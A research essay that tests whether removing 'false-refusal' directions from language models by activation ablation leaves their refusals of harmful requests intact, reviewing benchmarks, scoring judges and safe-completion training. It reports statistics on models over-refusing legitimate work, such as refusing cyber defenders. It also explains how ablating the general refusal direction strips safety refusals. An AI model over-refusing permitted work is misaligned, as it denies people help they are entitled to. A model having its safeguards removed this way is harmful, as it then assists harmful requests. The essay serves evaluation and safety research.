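# Does removing false refusals by ablation leave refusals of harmful requests intact?

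## False refusals, safety refusals and the claim to be tested

A false refusal is a language model's refusal of a request that is safe to answer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn during training to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud, weapons and the like, but they also come to refuse some safe requests that merely sound dangerous. Researchers have proposed remedies ranging from retraining to extra computation when the model answers. Ablation, which takes less computation, deletes a single direction from the numbers that a model computes as it reads a request. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, used ablation against false refusals and reported that the edited models answered more safe requests and still refused harmful ones. How well the evidence supports the claim about harmful requests is an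 open question.

### Why models refuse safe requests

In 2023 Meta's chat model Llama 2, asked where to buy a can of coke, replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal drugs. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) report that reply and present 250 hand-written safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. With its original standing instructions, Llama 2 refused 38% of these prompts outright and another 21.6% in part. It wholly or partly refused all 25 prompts that named a safe setting such as a sport or a video game, including a question about building a weapon in Minecraft. A smaller Llama 2 model that Wang and colleagues tested refused to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room, treating the question as one about violence.

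Röttger and colleagues attributed the pattern to lexical overfitting, meaning oversensitivity to particular words. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of it to the wording of the training data. Safety training typically pairs harmful requests with replies that open with a stock apology and then give a reason. Kim and Kim trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 safety examples, with and without the apology. The copy trained with both apology and reason answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts and refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The copy trained with only the reasons answered 71%, but it also showed a side effect that any remedy should be checked for, answering slightly more harmful requests on one of two test sets (6% against 2%).

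Single words still affect whether recent models refuse safe prompts. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took safe prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful association. Across eight openly available models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

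### What false refusals cost

A false refusal of a question about soft drinks wastes a few seconds, but false refusals do more harm to people whose work requires them to use alarming words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges with language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 291 requests (12.2%), all of which count as false refusals because every request came from a defender at a sanctioned event.

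Refusal rates were highest for urgent work, at 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak points in a machine's configuration) and 34.3% for malware analysis. The rate for reading logs was zero. Requests containing at least one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" and "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for other requests, a ratio of 2.72. Requests that mentioned the defending team, the competition or some other sign of authorisation were refused more often than the rest, at 21.8% against 11.6%.

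The headline figure is probably too high. The study identified refusals by matching text patterns, which counted deflections and vague answers along with flat denials. When three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand, they found refusals in 35%, compared with 50% using the patterns. Campbell (2026) overstates the result in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for general readers, by calling the whole 12.2% outright refusals. The three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, also date from 2024.

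Despite the ratio of 2.72, attack words can explain only a small share of the refusals. The two rates and the overall 12.2% imply that only about one request in twenty contained an attack word, and that those requests account for roughly 40 of the 291 refusals. The other 250 or so had some other trigger, and Campbell and colleagues found a likely one when they tried to predict refusals from the prompts. A numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning predicted refusals well (0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while attack words and claims of permission together did little better than guessing (0.57). The models seem to react to how close a request is in meaning to harmful ones, and a defender's question about malware is close in meaning to an attacker's.

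Time lost to refusals matters during a live security incident. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) recounts that the AI company Hugging Face had to switch models while investigating a break-in in July 2026 because its usual model refused the forensic work. Refusals can also hurt vendors. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests among models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening.

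Ablation cannot remove some of these refusals. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's model refused 17.4% of the questions in a medical licensing test set and 99.4% of a set of rare-disease cases. Each refused rare-disease case returned an empty response with a refusal code, which suggests that a filter stopped the exchange before the model wrote anything. Anthropic runs separate classifiers around its models, and its *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, warns that they will continue to block some benign uses. Anthropic can loosen such filters directly, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. Editing the model's own activations would not change an external filter, so the claim about ablation covers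 only the refusals that the model itself produces.

### Three kinds of request and two kinds of refusal

Researchers studying refusals sort requests into three kinds. A harmful request, such as one for help hurting someone, would be harmful to answer. A pseudo-harmful request is safe to answer but resembles a harmful one. The standard example is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A harmless request, such as a question about the benefits of yoga, is safe and doesn't resemble a harmful one. A safety refusal is a model's refusal of a harmful request, and a false refusal is its refusal of either kind of safe request.

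This sorting works well when the text alone shows that a request is harmless, as with a question about how to kill a Python process. It works less well for the cyber defenders' questions, because an attacker could ask them in the same words. The model receives only the text, so an edit that makes it answer the defender also makes it answer the attacker. Wang and colleagues concede that no clear line divides safe requests from unsafe ones, and their borderline example is a mild one, a cook asking how to cut the heads off fish. Any result about safety refusals staying intact therefore depends on where the people who assembled the test sets drew that line.

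### Activations, directions and ablation

A model processes a request through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, called an activation. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and some directions in that space correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic, a mood or a tendency to refuse.

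Researchers can look for such a direction by subtracting one average from another. They run the model on a batch of harmful requests, record the activations at a given layer and position, and average them. They do the same with a batch of harmless requests. The difference between the two averages is the refusal vector, and replacing the harmful batch with a pseudo-harmful one gives the false-refusal vector:

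refusal vector = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests

false-refusal vector = average on pseudo-harmful requests − average on harmless requests

Wang and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind. Averaging reduces the effect of any single request's topic and keeps whatever consistently differs between the two batches, which can include more than refusal. Harmful and pseudo-harmful requests share much of their vocabulary, and both make the model refuse, so we should expect the two vectors to overlap.

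Ablation takes an activation, measures how far it extends along a chosen direction, and subtracts exactly that much. Everything at right angles to the direction stays as it was. Let x be the activation and r the direction, scaled to length one. The dot product r·x, which comes from multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, measures how far x extends along r. The edited activation is then

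x′ = x − r(r·x)

In an example with two numbers instead of thousands, r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then r·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of r with the new activation x′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so x′ has no component along r.

Wang and colleagues remove the direction at every layer and every word position. They can also build the removal into the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so the edited model needs no extra computation to run. The edit is the same whether or not a request is harmful, so safety refusals survive only to the extent that they depend on something other than that direction.

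This is a serious worry because Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction governs refusal in general in 13 open chat models, so removing it removes safety refusals too. Wang and colleagues needed a direction tied only to false refusals. They tried to get one by orthogonalization, which subtracts from the false-refusal vector the part that points along the refusal vector.

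### The claim, and four ways a response can turn out

In their abstract Wang and colleagues write that their edit "reduces false refusal rate while preserving the model's safety and general capabilities". To test that, one has to restate it in terms of things one can count. The compliance rate is the share of requests in a test set that the model does not refuse. After the edit, then:

1. the compliance rate on pseudo-harmful requests rises;
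2. the compliance rate on harmful requests rises by no more than a stated margin;
3. the model's general ability, as standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and fluency measure it, is unchanged.

The margin is necessary because no finite test can show that the change is exactly zero. Wang and colleagues describe a "minimal effect" on safety refusals but give no number. Choosing the margin is partly a judgement about harm. With a margin of one percentage point, the model could answer up to ten more of every thousand harmful requests, which might be tolerable if the requests are for insulting jokes but would not be if they are for help with weapons.

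Each response to a request falls into one of four cells:

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Harmful compliance, if the answer gives real help | Safety refusal |
| **Safe request** (pseudo-harmful or harmless) | Useful answer | False refusal |

A test set of pseudo-harmful requests fills only the bottom row. A drop in false refusals means that responses have moved from the bottom right cell to the bottom left, but it doesn't show how the model responds to the harmful requests in the top row. A model that refuses nothing, for example, has no false refusals. Röttger and colleagues found that the original chat version of Mistral-7B came close to this. It refused only 4 of their 250 safe prompts, wholly or in part, and complied with even the most unsafe prompts. They had written 200 unsafe counterparts to their safe prompts to detect such models.

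Wang and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme case by ablating the general refusal vector from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The model's compliance rate rose from 14.8% to 100% on a hard set of pseudo-harmful requests, and from 2.3% to 93.0% on harmful requests. Measuring only false refusals would have made the ablation look completely successful.

The two compliance rates need to be reported side by side, because a single combined score can hide the loss of safety refusals. Kim and Kim, who also report the separate rates, use a common score called F1, which combines the share of answered requests that were safe with the share of safe requests that the model answered. Calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures for equal numbers of harmful and pseudo-harmful requests, F1 is about 0.25 for the original Llama 2 model and about 0.68 for the version with its refusals removed.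 The score more than doubles even though the safety refusals disappear, because the original model answered so few safe requests.

Testing only harmful requests is also a mistake, because a model that refuses everything would pass but be useless. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) asked models whether an AI agent should go ahead with a workplace action, such as sending a payment notice, or hold it for review. Across 30 model set-ups, the models wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe actions and wrongly held up 28.1% of the authorised ones. A benchmark that counted only unsafe actions would have rated them close to perfect. By contrast, in Anthropic's September 2026 results, Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser filters, rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

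## The original experiment and its results

Wang and colleagues presented their method in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They said that it requires no training and can be used on any model, and they tested it on five chat models. Two parts of the experiment bear on safety refusals. The first compares different vectors on one model and shows why the method needs orthogonalization. The second tests all five models before and after applying the method.

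### Building the vector

Before averaging any activations, Wang and colleagues keep only the requests that the model tends to refuse, because a given model may not refuse a request that sounds dangerous to a researcher. Without this filter, the pseudo-harmful average would mix requests that trigger a false refusal with requests that the model answers, and the resulting vector would have less to do with refusal. The filter also ties the vector to one model, because models differ in which safe requests they refuse.

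Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate vector, so a model with 32 layers and five positions to check has 160 candidates. Wang and colleagues choose among them using 32 requests that they left out of the averaging. This guards against choosing a vector that fits only the quirks of the 128 requests in each batch. But 32 requests is a small number for ranking so many candidates, and the top-ranked vector may be first partly by chance.

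The next step is orthogonalization. Let f be the false-refusal vector and r the refusal vector, scaled to length one. The part of f that points along r is r(r·f), and the method subtracts a multiple λ of it:

w = f − λ r(r·f)

The remaining overlap between w and r is w·r = (1 − λ)(f·r). At λ = 1 it is zero, so the two vectors are orthogonal. At λ = 0, w is the raw false-refusal vector. Values in between give what Wang and colleagues call partial orthogonalization.

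Finally, they scale w to length one and ablate it. The permanent version of the edit, in the weights, relies on the fact that each layer adds its output to a running total, and that the activation is this total. If no layer can add anything along w, the activation never acquires a component along w. For a weight matrix W whose output goes into the total, the edit is

W′ = W − w(wᵀW)

which applies the ablation formula to each column of the matrix.

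### What happens without orthogonalization

Wang and colleagues used the same operation to ablate three vectors, one at a time, from Llama-2-7B-chat. This model almost stopped refusing harmful requests when they removed the general refusal vector.

| Vector ablated from Llama-2-7B-chat | Compliance rate on harmful requests |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| False-refusal vector, orthogonalized | 3.1% |
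| False-refusal vector, raw | 46.1% |
| Refusal vector | 93.0% |

Ablating the raw false-refusal vector did about half the damage of ablating the refusal vector, even though the false-refusal vector came from safe requests. Orthogonalization removed almost all of that damage. The percentages fit a set of 128 harmful requests, of which the unedited model would have answered 3, the model with the orthogonalized edit 4, and the model with the raw edit 59. The two edits differ only in orthogonalization, so the part that the false-refusal vector shares with the refusal vector must account for the difference. This is the experiment's best evidence that the method works for the reason its designers give, but it comes from one model, and comparing two edits can't show that the better one is harmless.

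### A worked example in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the raw vector removes safety refusals. Let the horizontal axis be the refusal direction, and let the vertical axis stand for whatever else sets pseudo-harmful requests apart from harmless ones, such as an alarming word used in an innocent sense. Suppose the averages are:

- harmless requests at (0, 0)
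- harmful requests at (4, 0)
- pseudo-harmful requests at (3, 2)

The refusal vector is then (4, 0) and the raw false-refusal vector is (3, 2). The second points mostly along the first.

Ablating the raw vector, (3, 2), from the harmful point, (4, 0), subtracts the point's projection onto the vector. The dot product of the two is 12 and the squared length of the vector is 13, so the projection is 12/13 × (3, 2), or about (2.77, 1.85). The harmful point moves to about (1.23, −1.85), and its refusal component falls from 4 to about 1.2. The pseudo-harmful point moves to (0, 0), where the harmless requests are.

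Ablating the raw vector leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the harmful point's refusal component, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Here c is about 0.83, so 31% remains. With a cosine of 0.5, 75% would remain, and with a cosine of 0.9, only 19%. The damage therefore depends heavily on how similarly a particular model represents the two kinds of refusal.

Full orthogonalization (λ = 1) subtracts the part of (3, 2) that points along the refusal direction, (3, 0), and leaves the vertical vector (0, 2). Ablating this vector sets every point's vertical coordinate to zero and doesn't change the horizontal one. The harmful point stays at (4, 0) and the pseudo-harmful point moves only to (3, 0), so both keep their refusal components.

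Full orthogonalization thus leaves the shared direction intact for both kinds of refusal, so some false refusals should remain. If refusal depended only on the horizontal axis, all of them would remain. Wang and colleagues found fewer false refusals after the edit, so in real models the vertical part must also contribute to refusal, either directly or through its effect on later layers.

### Adjusting λ

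A smaller λ weakens this protection but reduces false refusals further. With λ = 0.8, subtracting 0.8 × (3, 0) = (2.4, 0) from (3, 2) leaves (0.6, 2), which leans slightly towards the refusal direction and has a squared length of 4.36. The harmful point's dot product with this vector is 2.4, so ablation removes 2.4/4.36 × (0.6, 2), or about (0.33, 1.10), and the refusal component falls from 4 to 3.67. For the pseudo-harmful point, the dot product is 5.8 and the refusal component falls from 3 to 2.20.

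The same calculation for other values gives:

| λ | Refusal component left, harmful | Refusal component left, pseudo-harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.91 | 2.64 |
| 0.8 | 3.67 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 0.96 |
| 0 (raw vector) | 1.23 | 0.00 |

The first reductions in λ lower the harmful point only slightly. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.9 lowers the pseudo-harmful point by 0.36 and the harmful one by 0.09, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0 lowers them by 0.96 and 1.33 respectively. This is because, close to λ = 1, the drop in the harmful point grows with the square of 1 − λ, while the drop in the pseudo-harmful point grows in proportion to 1 − λ.

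Suppose the model refuses whenever the refusal component exceeds 2.5. It refuses both requests before the edit and at λ = 1, only the harmful one at λ = 0.8, and neither at λ = 0. With these numbers, a λ of around 0.8 is best. But real requests vary around their averages, and a harmful request that starts with a component of 2.6 would drop below the threshold at λ = 0.8. The harmful requests most likely to be answered after the edit are those the model only just refused before it.

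Wang and colleagues present this adjustability as an advantage because it lets a developer calibrate how readily a model refuses. Setting λ = 0 gives the raw vector, with which Llama-2-7B answered nearly half of the harmful requests. A safety result at one value of λ is weak evidence about safety at another, so a developer who lowers λ to remove more false refusals has to repeat the harmful-request tests at the new setting.

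### What the example leaves out

In the example, the harmful point stays at exactly 4 when λ = 1, but the example covers only the geometry of a single layer. A real model passes the edited activation on to further layers, which don't preserve right angles. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether this matters. It found two directions at right angles that both controlled refusal, ablated one, and tracked the other through the model on 128 harmful requests. The second direction became weaker in the later layers. Swapping the two directions gave the same result.

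This result shows that making a vector orthogonal to the refusal vector doesn't guarantee that ablating it is safe. It doesn't measure how much Wang and colleagues' vector interferes with safety refusals, because both of those directions controlled refusal in general. Ablating one vector at all layers adds another risk. If the refusal direction differs somewhat between layers, a vector orthogonal to it at one layer can still overlap with it at another. Whether safety refusals survive therefore needs to be tested on each model.

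### Results on the five models

Wang and colleagues tested all five models on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests, and on a separate set of 128 other harmful requests. The table shows how many models complied more often, equally often or less often after the orthogonalized edit.

| Test set | Compliance rose | No change | Compliance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 3 models, by 2 points each | 2 models | None |
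| 128 other harmful requests | 3 models | None | 2 models |

On the second set, compliance rose from 1.6% to 5.4% for Llama-2-7B and from 3.1% to 6.1% for Llama-3-8B. These increases are small compared with the 44-point rise that the raw vector caused, and they support the claim that orthogonalization prevents a collapse of safety refusals. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), by a different team, adds some support. It applied the method to four other models, and their safety scores on plain harmful requests changed by only −3 to +5 points.

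The stronger claim, that the edit preserves safety, depends on how large a rise in answered harmful requests is tolerated. Llama-2-7B's rise of 3.8 points would pass with a margin of five points but fail with a margin of one. That model answered more than three times as many harmful requests as before, and Llama-3-8B about twice as many. The counts are small, roughly two requests rising to seven and four rising to eight, so chance could account for much of the change or could equally be hiding a larger one.

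Llama-2-7B's compliance rate also differs between the two parts of the experiment. It rose from 2.3% to 3.1% in the comparison of vectors and from 1.6% to 5.4% in the main results. Quoting only the first pair would make the edit look almost free of side effects, so the second pair is the more cautious one to cite.

The choice of test requests probably also favours the method. The 128 harmful test requests come from the same sources as the harmful requests that Wang and colleagues used to build the refusal vector. Orthogonalization protects the direction that those sources define, so it should work best on requests with similar topics and phrasing. Other harmful requests, such as those spread over a long conversation or set in a fictional story, might make the model refuse partly along other directions, which the edit does not protect. The results are therefore good evidence about direct requests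 of a familiar type but much weaker evidence about harmful requests in general.

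## What harmful-request tests contain and how answers are scored

Wang and colleagues took their harmful requests from public test sets, as most teams that study refusal do. The requests are more plainly harmful in some sets than in others, and teams use different rules to decide whether a model has refused. Both choices affect whether safety refusals appear intact. A change of rule is the most likely reason that Llama-2-7B's compliance rates on harmful requests differ between the two parts of Wang and colleagues' experiment.

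### The test sets

The 128 harmful test requests come from a pool that combines AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and material from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a research competition. JailbreakBench supplied requests from outside that pool as a check. Other teams often use HarmBench or SORRY-Bench. The people who assembled each of these sets labeled its requests harmful before any model answered them.

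The table gives the sizes of the main sets. For AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the figure is the number of requests left after *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) dropped those that no model answered or that every model handled alike.

| Test set | Requests | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful instructions |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Harmful requests |
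| HarmBench | 400 | Harmful requests of three types, in seven subject areas |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | Harmful requests |
| XSTest, unsafe half | 200 | Harmful counterparts to the safe half |
| XSTest, safe half | 250 | Hand-written pseudo-harmful requests of ten types |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | The most difficult part of OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 pseudo-harmful requests |
| OKTest | 350 | Safe questions |

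In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) count 199 direct requests in HarmBench, 99 that come inside a longer scenario and 100 that ask for copyrighted text, excluding two lost in scoring. Cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities each account for more than 60 requests, chemical and biological harm for 56, and harassment for 25. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, so a quarter of the HarmBench score has little to do with refusing dangerous requests.

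Among the tests for false refusals, XSTest contains requests that Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand, while OR-Bench and OKTest contain requests generated by language models. A generated set can be far larger, but someone still has to check that its requests are safe. If it includes a few harmful ones, a model that correctly refuses them looks overcautious, and an edit that makes the model answer them looks like an improvement.

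Wang and colleagues also narrowed XSTest to 66 safe prompts that Llama-2-7B was especially likely to refuse. The set is hard for that model, which answered 13.6% of the prompts before the edit, but easy for Llama-3-8B, which already answered 86.4%. The researchers used OR-Bench-Hard requests both to build the false-refusal vector and to test it, and Llama-2-7B's compliance rate on that benchmark rose by 51 points. On OKTest, which was not used to build the vector, it rose by 6 points.

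### Why blatant requests can miss damage

Current models refuse nearly everything in several of these sets. Stewart and colleagues examined results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. On the unsafe half of XSTest and two similar sets, the average model passed between 92% and 94% of the requests. A response passed only if two judge models both gave it full marks. Of the four harmful-request sets, only HarmBench still separated the models well, with an average pass rate of 67%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also reports substantial ceiling effects in safety tests.

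Item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use, explains why such requests are poor instruments for detecting a small change. It gives each model an ability θ and each request a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the request separates stronger models from weaker ones. The probability that the model passes, which for a harmful request means refusing it, is

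P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The information the response gives about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. A request that the model refuses half the time gives about thirteen times as much information as an equally discriminating request that it refuses 98% of the time.

The two-dimensional example of ablation shows the same thing from inside the model. At λ = 0.8, ablation changes a harmful request from refused to answered only if its refusal component started just above the threshold, between 2.50 and 2.73. A test set with no requests in that narrow range would show no damage, however many requests it contained.

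Blatantly harmful requests are still useful for detecting a collapse in refusals, and they were enough to expose the damage from ablating the raw false-refusal vector. But the five unedited models answered at most 5% of the requests in either of Wang and colleagues' harmful sets, so both sets consist mostly of requests that the models refuse easily. A near-zero change in the share answered is strong evidence that the edit did not disable safety refusals, but much weaker evidence that the boundary between what the models refuse and what they answer stayed where it was.

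### Matched safe and harmful requests

A better way to test whether a model distinguishes safe requests from harmful ones is to pair each safe request with a harmful one that resembles it. If the model answers the safe request and refuses the harmful one, it must be responding to the difference between them, because neither shared vocabulary nor a general tendency to refuse or comply can explain the result.

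Wang and colleagues ran their edited Llama-2-7B on both halves of XSTest when they compared their method with others. It answered 85.2% of the safe prompts and none of the unsafe ones. WildGuard, a model that classifies responses, scored the answers, and two people checked the scoring. This result is reassuring because the model could still tell the two halves apart. However, the paired prompts in XSTest are much more alike in wording than in degree of harm. For example, a question about killing a Python process is paired with one about killing a person, which almost any model will refuse. Passing therefore shows that the edited model doesn't rely on the word "kill", but not how it handles two requests that are close in meaning.

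*FORTRESS*, a test from Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, covers national-security and public-safety risks. It pairs each harmful prompt with a benign version and scores models separately for risk and over-refusal, both out of 100, with lower scores being better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.29 and 1.4. DeepSeek-R1 almost never refused a benign request (0.06) but had the highest risk score, 78.05. OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 and 5.2, so a low risk score doesn't require refusing a fifth of benign requests. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are more useful for showing the trade-off than for ranking current models.

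Researchers could test an edited model in the same way. If ablation removes only false refusals, the over-refusal score should fall and the risk score should stay the same. If the over-refusal score falls but the risk score rises, the edit has merely made the model more willing to answer in general.

### How judges label a response

Somebody or something has to decide what each response counts as. The four common kinds of judge make different mistakes.

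| Judge | What it treats as harmful compliance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Any response without a listed phrase | Ignores what the response contains |
| Classifier | A response that a trained model labels as compliant | Repeats the classifier's own errors |
| Graded rubric | A response that gives enough specific help | Depends on where the cut-off lies |
| People | A response that readers consider harmful | Slow, costly and open to disagreement |

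Wang and colleagues' phrase list has 13 entries, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". A response that starts with one of them counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as compliance. This method is fast and repeatable, and it works well on models that refuse in stock phrases.

A list of refusal phrases fails when a model declines without using any of them. Wang and colleagues asked Gemma-7B to pose as an expert and write an article arguing that 5G causes COVID-19. With the raw vector ablated (λ = 0), the model wrote an article with a headline, an expert narrator and no refusal phrase, but the article called the theory a delusion and said that no scientific evidence supports it. A phrase list counts this as harmful compliance, although the article would not help anyone spread the rumour.

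Scoring answers by whether they start with a listed refusal phrase can also make the edit look better than it is on safe requests. When asked how to steal someone's heart, Llama-2-7B with the fully orthogonalized edit replied that this is impossible because the heart is an organ inside the body. The reply doesn't start with a listed phrase, so it counts as a successful answer.

The opening of a response can also be misleading about whether the model refused. At λ = 0.8, the same model's response to a request for shopping software that sets prices by customers' ethnicity began with a statement that it would be happy to help, then called the idea illegal and declined. Other responses open with an apology but go on to give real help. Text patterns also overcounted refusals in Campbell and colleagues' study of cyber defenders.

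Wang and colleagues noticed what they call a minor gap between phrase matching and human labels on harmful requests, and for their main results they switched to WildGuard. They kept the phrase list for their comparison of vectors and their experiments with λ. The effect on Llama-2-7B is larger than "minor" suggests:

| Judge | Before the edit | After the edit | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 2.3% | 3.1% | 0.8 points |
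| WildGuard | 1.6% | 5.4% | 3.8 points |

WildGuard found less compliance than the phrase list before the edit and more after it, so adding a constant can't convert one judge's scores into the other's. After the edit, the phrase list counted about four of the 128 responses as compliance and WildGuard about seven. If both judges labelled the same responses, at least three of WildGuard's seven must have opened with a refusal phrase. Either WildGuard mislabelled them or the edited model had started apologising and then helping. The second would be a loss of safety that phrase matching cannot detect. Reading those few responses would show which explanation is right.

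The 46.1% rate for the raw vector and the 93.0% rate for the refusal vector come from the phrase list. Some of those answers may resemble Gemma's article, so the rates are a better measure of lost refusals than of harmful help. The gap between these rates and 3.1% is too large for such scoring errors to explain.

The false-refusal results also conflict. One table gives the edited Llama-2-7B a compliance rate of 57.6% on the 66 hard XSTest prompts, and another gives 42.4%. These add up to 100%, so one may be the refusal rate. Either way, the model answered many more of these prompts than before, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

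Classifiers also have blind spots. Wang and colleagues used WildGuard to find responses that fully comply with a harmful request, so it is unclear how much partial help it missed. Two scores on the same test set can also be incomparable if they come from different classifiers or different ways of asking the questions. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original benchmark wraps its requests in 16 kinds of attack and uses its own classifier, while HELM Safety asks the questions directly and uses different graders. A model's HarmBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which procedure produced it.

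Graded rubrics measure how much help a response gives. StrongREJECT scores a response on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer is, so a vague or useless answer scores low even if it contains no refusal phrase. FORTRESS gives each prompt its own short list of questions about what a harmful answer would contain. Scale Labs prefers these questions to keyword checks, which it considers brittle, and has a panel of language models answer them for each response.

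Any judge that turns a score into a yes or no is unreliable near its cut-off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put the same questions to the same hosted models more than once. The typical model's label changed on 2.8% of questions when the judge was a classifier, and on 25% when the judge measured similarity to reference answers and applied a threshold. Some of that variation came from the hosting services, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average. Anyone comparing a model before and after an edit should still run the unedited model twice to see how much its labels vary without the edit.

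Human readers can recognise a sarcastic article or a useless instruction, so researchers check the other judges against human judgments. But people are too slow to score every run of every model. A sensible compromise is to score everything automatically and have people read each harmful-request response whose label changed after the edit. For Llama-2-7B, the net change was only about seven responses across the two harmful sets, so there would probably have been little to read.

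### Partial answers and safe completions

Partial answers are harder for all of these judges to score. For example, a model asked about a dangerous chemical reaction might explain why it is dangerous but leave out the quantities. If the only labels are "refusal" and "compliance", scoring partial answers as compliance makes harmless explanations look like safety failures, while scoring them as refusals hides any that leak one important detail.

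Such responses have become more common because developers now train for them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to answer directly when the request is harmless, to give general guidance without operational detail when the subject is restricted, and to refuse and offer alternatives when it can't safely help even in part. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research with similar aims and proposes using steering to make refusals more constructive.

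During training, each response earns a reward r = h × s, where h measures helpfulness and s measures safety, both from 0 to 1. A detailed dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. General safety advice with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would earn 0.6. Training therefore favors useful responses that the safety policy allows.

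Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two requests for the same information about igniting fireworks material from a distance. One is worded like an engineering exercise, and the other states the aim more bluntly. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was trained to refuse, answered the technical version in full and rejected the blunt one. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, classes such questions as dual-use, since the person asking might be planning a holiday display or building explosives. GPT-5 withheld the specifications when given the technical version and suggested professional standards and suppliers' data instead. Its reply begins with "Sorry", which isn't on Wang and colleagues' list of refusal openings, so a judge that checks only for those openings would record full compliance.

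To evaluate the method, Yuan and colleagues scored each response as safe or unsafe and graded the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 (no value) to 4 (a full answer). They trained two versions of one model that differed only in safety training and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. On malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored more than one point higher for helpfulness. Counting refusals would have missed this gain or misclassified some of it as lost safety.

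They also graded unsafe answers by severity. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Two models can therefore give equally many unsafe answers but differ greatly in how dangerous those answers are. The same could be true of one model before and after ablation, and a compliance rate would not show the difference.

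A language model gave most of these grades, but human reviewers agreed with the general pattern. Between three and five reviewers compared responses to each of 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. All the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, so the comparison didn't test responses about hate speech or private data.

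Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 that had learned to refuse outright, and a refuse-or-comply measure suits those models fairly well. Repeating the test on current models would require grading safety and helpfulness separately. Otherwise, an edit could make a model include dangerous details it used to leave out of its partial answers, without changing its refusal count.

### How much the benchmarks overlap

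Testing on more benchmarks may not fix these weaknesses, because benchmarks with different names often measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and Shah, two independent researchers, worked with two colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, to find out how far safety benchmarks overlap. They collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and used item response theory to score each model on each one. They then looked at how the scores varied together across the 134 models with complete data.

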